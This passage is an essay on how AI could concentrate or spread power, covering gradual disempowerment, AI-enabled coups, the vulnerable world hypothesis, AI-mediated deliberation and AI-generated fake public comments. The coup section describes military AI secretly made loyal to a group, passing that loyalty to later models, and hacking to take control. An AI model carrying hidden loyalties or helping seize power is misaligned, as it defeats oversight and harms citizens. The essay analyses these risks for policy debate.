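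Encryption can protect people against opponents with far more computing power, since even a company with a million computers can't search through every 128-bit key. Similarly, the activists Gladstein described needed AI that could build a working app, but it did not have to be better than their government's AI.

The stronger side can sometimes raise the level of capability needed to expose wrongdoing. A firm could use AI to hide evidence of fraud in millions of pages, or to work out which employee leaked it. Exposing a fraud also changes little unless a court, newspaper or electorate acts on it. So a small amount of capability may be enough to refuse or reveal something, but people usually need functioning institutions to reverse it.

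### If institutions stop needing people

Much of the public's power comes from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that AI could take this power away even if machines never rebel. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but they also have influence because economies and governments cannot run without their work.

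In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies serve people who have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, whoever owns the AI gets that income and much of the influence over what the economy produces.

States also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-run state to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to bargain with their citizens. Elections might continue, but a government that could raise money and keep order without its citizens would lose less by ignoring them.

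Kulveit and colleagues expect even reluctant leaders to hand decisions to AI, because companies and states that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Firms that grow rich from AI can also spend money to change the laws and public attitudes that constrain them. Meanwhile, people could become richer in absolute terms, as the individual in the toy model did, without noticing how much influence they had lost.

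Wide access to AI does not protect workers' bargaining power. If an AI assistant can do a translator's job, the translator gains little bargaining power by owning a copy, because the employer has one too. She would gain more by owning a share of the business.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about what he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. He argues that elites who no longer depended on workers would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income. A dominant AI industry could also punish a country by cutting off its access to AI.

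Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change reinforces the others and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval well before the technology arrives.

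Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answered "Not necessarily". They claim that resistance would be difficult, though Jedlička is right that they say little about what it might look like. But his historical examples come from societies that still needed their people. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike and won limits on how studios could use AI to replace them. The strike worked because the studios could not yet make their programmes without writers.

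Other evidence suggests that people can have political power even when the economy does not need their work. Retired people do little paid work but have a lot of political influence in most democracies because they vote. Norway became rich from oil and stayed democratic, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong. These examples make Kulveit and colleagues' conclusion less certain for established democracies than for countries where citizens' economic importance is their main protection. They also suggest that people should secure their political rights before their work loses its value.

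### Seizing power without accomplices

AI could also concentrate power suddenly. Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many people to help, or at least not to interfere, and some of them may refuse. Large projects have generally needed many people's cooperation too. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that a small group with enough AI workers might not need anyone else's cooperation.

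It describes several ways this could happen in a country with automated armed forces. Officials might openly train military AI to obey the head of state instead of the law. Someone at the company that builds the systems might secretly make them loyal to a particular person or group, and the systems could pass on that loyalty when they help train the next generation. Or a country or company with a large lead in hacking might take control of the systems.

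These are predictions about AI much more capable than today's. Hadshar says that if AI stopped improving now, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not much about the extreme kind. 80,000 Hours also accepts that competition between companies might keep similar models in many hands. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how whoever is ahead could make a temporary lead permanent, for instance by filing huge numbers of patents or shaping regulation in their favour.

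People who worry about AI-enabled coups are not generally opposed to wide access. 80,000 Hours recommends sharing the best AI capabilities widely "whenever this is safe", and otherwise giving them to several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. This seems right, because different people can use access for different kinds of oversight. An ordinary citizen with an excellent chatbot can't inspect a military system for hidden loyalties, but an auditor with a comparable model and a legal right to examine the system might be able to.

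### A world in which anyone could do enormous harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made one of the best-known arguments against letting everyone have powerful technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a technology that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from ordinary materials.

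Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make catastrophe extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably stop people from secretly preparing an attack, no authority can make all countries cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even if it badly hurt them too.

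Simple arithmetic shows why he worries about the number of people with access. Suppose one person in ten million would use such a weapon. If a billion people have access, about 100 of them would use it. If only 1,000 people have access, the chance that any of them would use it is about one in 10,000. No plausible improvement in public education or mental health care would make the larger group as safe as the smaller one.

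Bostrom's possible remedies include surveillance of nearly everyone and much stronger global government. He recognises that both could lead to tyranny. He claims only that nobody can confidently rule out the hypothesis, not that it is true.

Bostrom's argument is strongest for a weapon that one person could use and nobody could stop. A model such as GLM-5.3 does not fit that description well, because defenders can repair many of the flaws it finds and most successful attacks do limited damage. An AI model that could guide an amateur through making a contagious pathogen would be much closer to Bostrom's example. His argument therefore supports restricting particular capabilities more than restricting powerful AI in general.

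His remedies also create the danger that 80,000 Hours describes. A system that watched everyone to prevent attacks would be very valuable to someone planning to seize power, because opponents could not organise in secret. The 1,000 people with access in the arithmetic above are unlikely to use the weapon on the world, but they may use it to rule over others.

### The case for distribution

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, opposes letting only governments and a few laboratories have advanced AI. In his July 2026 Windows on Theory essay, *All Watched Over*, he writes, "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He applies this to AI systems as well as the people who control them. He credits the survival of American democracy to checks and balances, not to the virtue of its presidents, and thinks a decentralised future is unlikely to come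 from a centralised project.

Barak accepts that the dangers are real. But he points out that the Soviet spies of the 1950s were real too, as were the terrorists when the NSA built its surveillance programmes, and he argues that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) makes a related complaint that safety debates focus on misuse and neglect how AI's power gets distributed.

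Bostrom could reply that no Soviet spy or terrorist had a weapon that could destroy civilisation, so the comparison assumes the danger is limited. Barak also admits that AI is becoming harder to distribute, because the best systems need ever larger data centres, whereas the computers that hobbyists wanted to free in the 1970s were becoming smaller and cheaper. He says society must build distribution into AI from the start, but does not explain how.

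Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism* for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, air filters, secure software and encryption. He reasoned that where defence is easy, people can resist both criminals and conquerors without a powerful central authority. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains have helped it stay decentralised.

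This answers Bostrom directly. If clean indoor air stopped most epidemics, an amateur's pathogen would do less harm, and governments would have less reason to watch everyone. But people have to develop and install defences before an attack, and in Commey's model slow defenders can easily waste a head start. Researchers also can't always improve defence without improving offence, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. Buterin later discussed an emergency brake that would shut down large AI computers unless several international bodies regularly approved their use. So even a committed supporter of decentralisation would accept central control over some hardware if the danger were great enough.

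Arvind Narayanan, who doubted the cypherpunks' hopes for encryption, wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor. They contrast nonproliferation (keeping powerful models in few hands) with resilience (preparing society to withstand misuse). They argue that nonproliferation would be hard to enforce as models became cheaper to make, and would concentrate power in a few companies whose failures could affect everyone. They would put most defences where attacks happen. For example, an email filter can stop a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

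Their argument depends partly on the view that AI will change society over decades, because organisations adopt new technology slowly. AI's abilities have advanced very quickly since they wrote, but slow adoption is still common. It hurt defenders in Project Glasswing, because AI found serious flaws much faster than volunteers could patch them. Resilience needs money and staff, and the organisations with the least of both are often the most exposed.

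Kulveit and colleagues would raise a different objection to all three proposals, which is that a society can be resilient against attackers and still stop responding to its citizens. The internet's history partly supports this worry. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that large companies grew on the internet's open standards and then built closed services on top of them. Billions of people got access, but a few companies came to control the services many of them used.

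Supporters of distribution can answer that restricting AI to a few trusted organisations would give them this control from the start. For most present uses of AI, that argument seems stronger than the case for restriction, because one user can do only limited harm and the people who hold the restricted models are not accountable to anyone outside. The case for restriction would be stronger for a capability that let one person kill millions. Neither wide access nor restriction gives the public a way to make decisions, but AI might help with that separate problem directly.

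### AI and group decisions

Large groups have trouble deliberating. Everyone can vote, but a million people can't hold a conversation. A citizens' assembly can have a proper discussion, but only by leaving almost everybody out. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, built an AI mediator to help groups find common ground. They called it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher known for his work on public discussion. It works like this:

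1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that might express what the group agrees on.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system counts these rankings as votes and picks a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their comments to write and choose a new one.
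5. The members say whether they prefer the first winner or the revised one.

The experiments had 5,734 participants, and each question took about 15 minutes. Participants found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators. They preferred the AI's version 56% of the time, according to Positive News' *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground*, a modest advantage over the 50% expected if the two were equally good. The AI was also much faster, taking seconds while the human mediators took several minutes. Groups were less divided after the discussion. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members represented the British population.

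The simulated vote contributed most to the quality of the statements, according to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. They prefer counting rankings to adding up scores because people can exaggerate their scores. Suppose three people rate two statements from 1 to 7:

| | Statement X | Statement Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |
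| Cat, honestly | 4 | 5 |
| Cat, exaggerating | 1 | 7 |

With honest scores, X wins by 16 points to 15. If Cat exaggerates, Y wins by 17 to 13. With rankings, X wins by two votes to one either way. But rankings also ignore real differences in how much people care. If X would ruin Cat and hardly affect the others, the group might be wrong to choose it.

Whoever designs the system decides how to handle such cases. The Habermas Machine gave majority and minority views fair weight in its first statements, but gave minorities extra weight after receiving the criticisms. Not everyone would welcome this. Cohen and Kugelberg argued in a letter to *Science*, *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes* (2025), that participants may trust the machine because they misunderstand such choices and think it is objective. MINT, a philosophy research group, summarises their letter.

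Critics also question whether agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Communications of the ACM points out that the experiments did not measure whether opponents came to respect one another, so the AI may only have found wording that covered up a disagreement. Better evidence on respect comes from a randomised trial of a different tool, an assistant that suggested how to rephrase messages in divisive online conversations (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, 2023). When one person had the assistant, their partner rated the conversation more highly and both became more willing to let political opponents speak, though neither changed their views on policy.

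People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They had not tried a working system, so experience might change their minds. But if sceptics stay away, these discussions will over-represent people who like AI.

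Scale creates another difficulty. A model can summarise the opinions of a million people, but if each writes 100 words, one person reading full time would need more than three years to check the summary. Members also have to keep reading and replying as the discussion changes. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would allow many more people to be represented but remove them from the discussion, which is the kind of change that worries Kulveit and colleagues. People would need a way to check and reverse what their representatives had agreed to.

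None of the Habermas Machine experiments produced a binding decision. Taiwan has come closer to connecting AI-assisted public discussion with binding rules. In 2024 its government texted 200,000 random phone numbers, inviting people to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, and 447 took part in small online groups with help from AI. That July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who pays for advertisements. The government already wanted to act against scams, so a similar law might have passed anyway.

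### Fake participation

AI can also make public consultation less useful. Officials have traditionally treated a large number of letters as a sign that many people cared enough to write, but that sign was already weak before language models. In 2017 the US communications regulator received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A 19-year-old student had submitted more than 7.7 million of them with simple software.

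Those comments were fairly easy to detect because many were repetitive or used obviously invented names. Language models can make each comment different. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early model to submit 1,001 comments on a proposed change to public health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments submitted, and the people he tested could not tell them from human ones. He later asked the government to disregard them. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent about 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators as an experiment. The legislators answered emails written by AI almost as often as those written by people.

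Lobbyists have since used AI in a real dispute. In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles area voted down rules meant to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times later reported that opponents had used an AI-powered advocacy service to generate more than 20,000 comments, and that some of the supposed senders told the agency they had not written to it. Nobody can say how much the comments affected the vote. Such a service may also help people express opinions they actually hold, so officials need to know who is behind a message as well as whether AI wrote it.

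The first toy model is most accurate for tasks like flooding, because a thousand times as much computing can produce a thousand times as many letters. A wealthy organisation therefore gains more from flooding than a residents' association does. Random selection, which Taiwan used, is a good defence because nobody can increase their chance of an invitation by writing more. Agencies could also check identities, but this might deter people who have reason to stay anonymous.

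AI can also help outsiders take part honestly. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, Schneier and Sanders describe how Takahiro Anno, a candidate for governor of Tokyo in 2024, used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions from voters. He came fifth, but won a seat in parliament the next year as leader of a new party. AI was not the only reason he did well. His campaigns attracted attention partly because they were unusual, and that advantage will disappear as more candidates do the same. Schneier and Sanders also warn that AI helps people who already govern. A new president may struggle to get a large civil service to follow instructions, but can easily change the instructions of an AI system that has replaced part of it.

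### A say over AI

Very few AI users influence what the models refuse to do, which institutions use them, or who gets new models first. Customers can switch companies, and people with an open-weight model can change their own copy. Neither group can change the system their employer uses to assess them or the one their government uses to decide on benefits. To change those systems, people need a say in how others use AI, which they can have even if they never use it themselves.

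AI companies have experimented with consulting the public. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for people to take part in decisions about AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed the results and found that the projects shared several rarely stated assumptions. They encourage other kinds of participation, perhaps started by people outside the technology industry. Also in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and trained an experimental model on the result. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had adopted one principle from the exercise, about respecting the rights of disabled people.

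The participants influenced a real product, but Anthropic chose which of their ideas to use. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes grading such exercises by how much decision-making power has moved from a company or government to a democratic process. The test is useful because a consultation can be large, fair and well run and still leave the company free to ignore it. Using AI to improve a discussion would also earn a low grade if nobody has to act on the outcome.

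The Hollywood writers got a contract rather than just a consultation. It says that studios can't treat AI as a writer or make writers use it, and must tell writers when material they are given came from AI. The writers had a union that could negotiate for all of them, a vote on the agreement and the ability to strike again if the studios broke it. They did not own an AI model or need special access to one.
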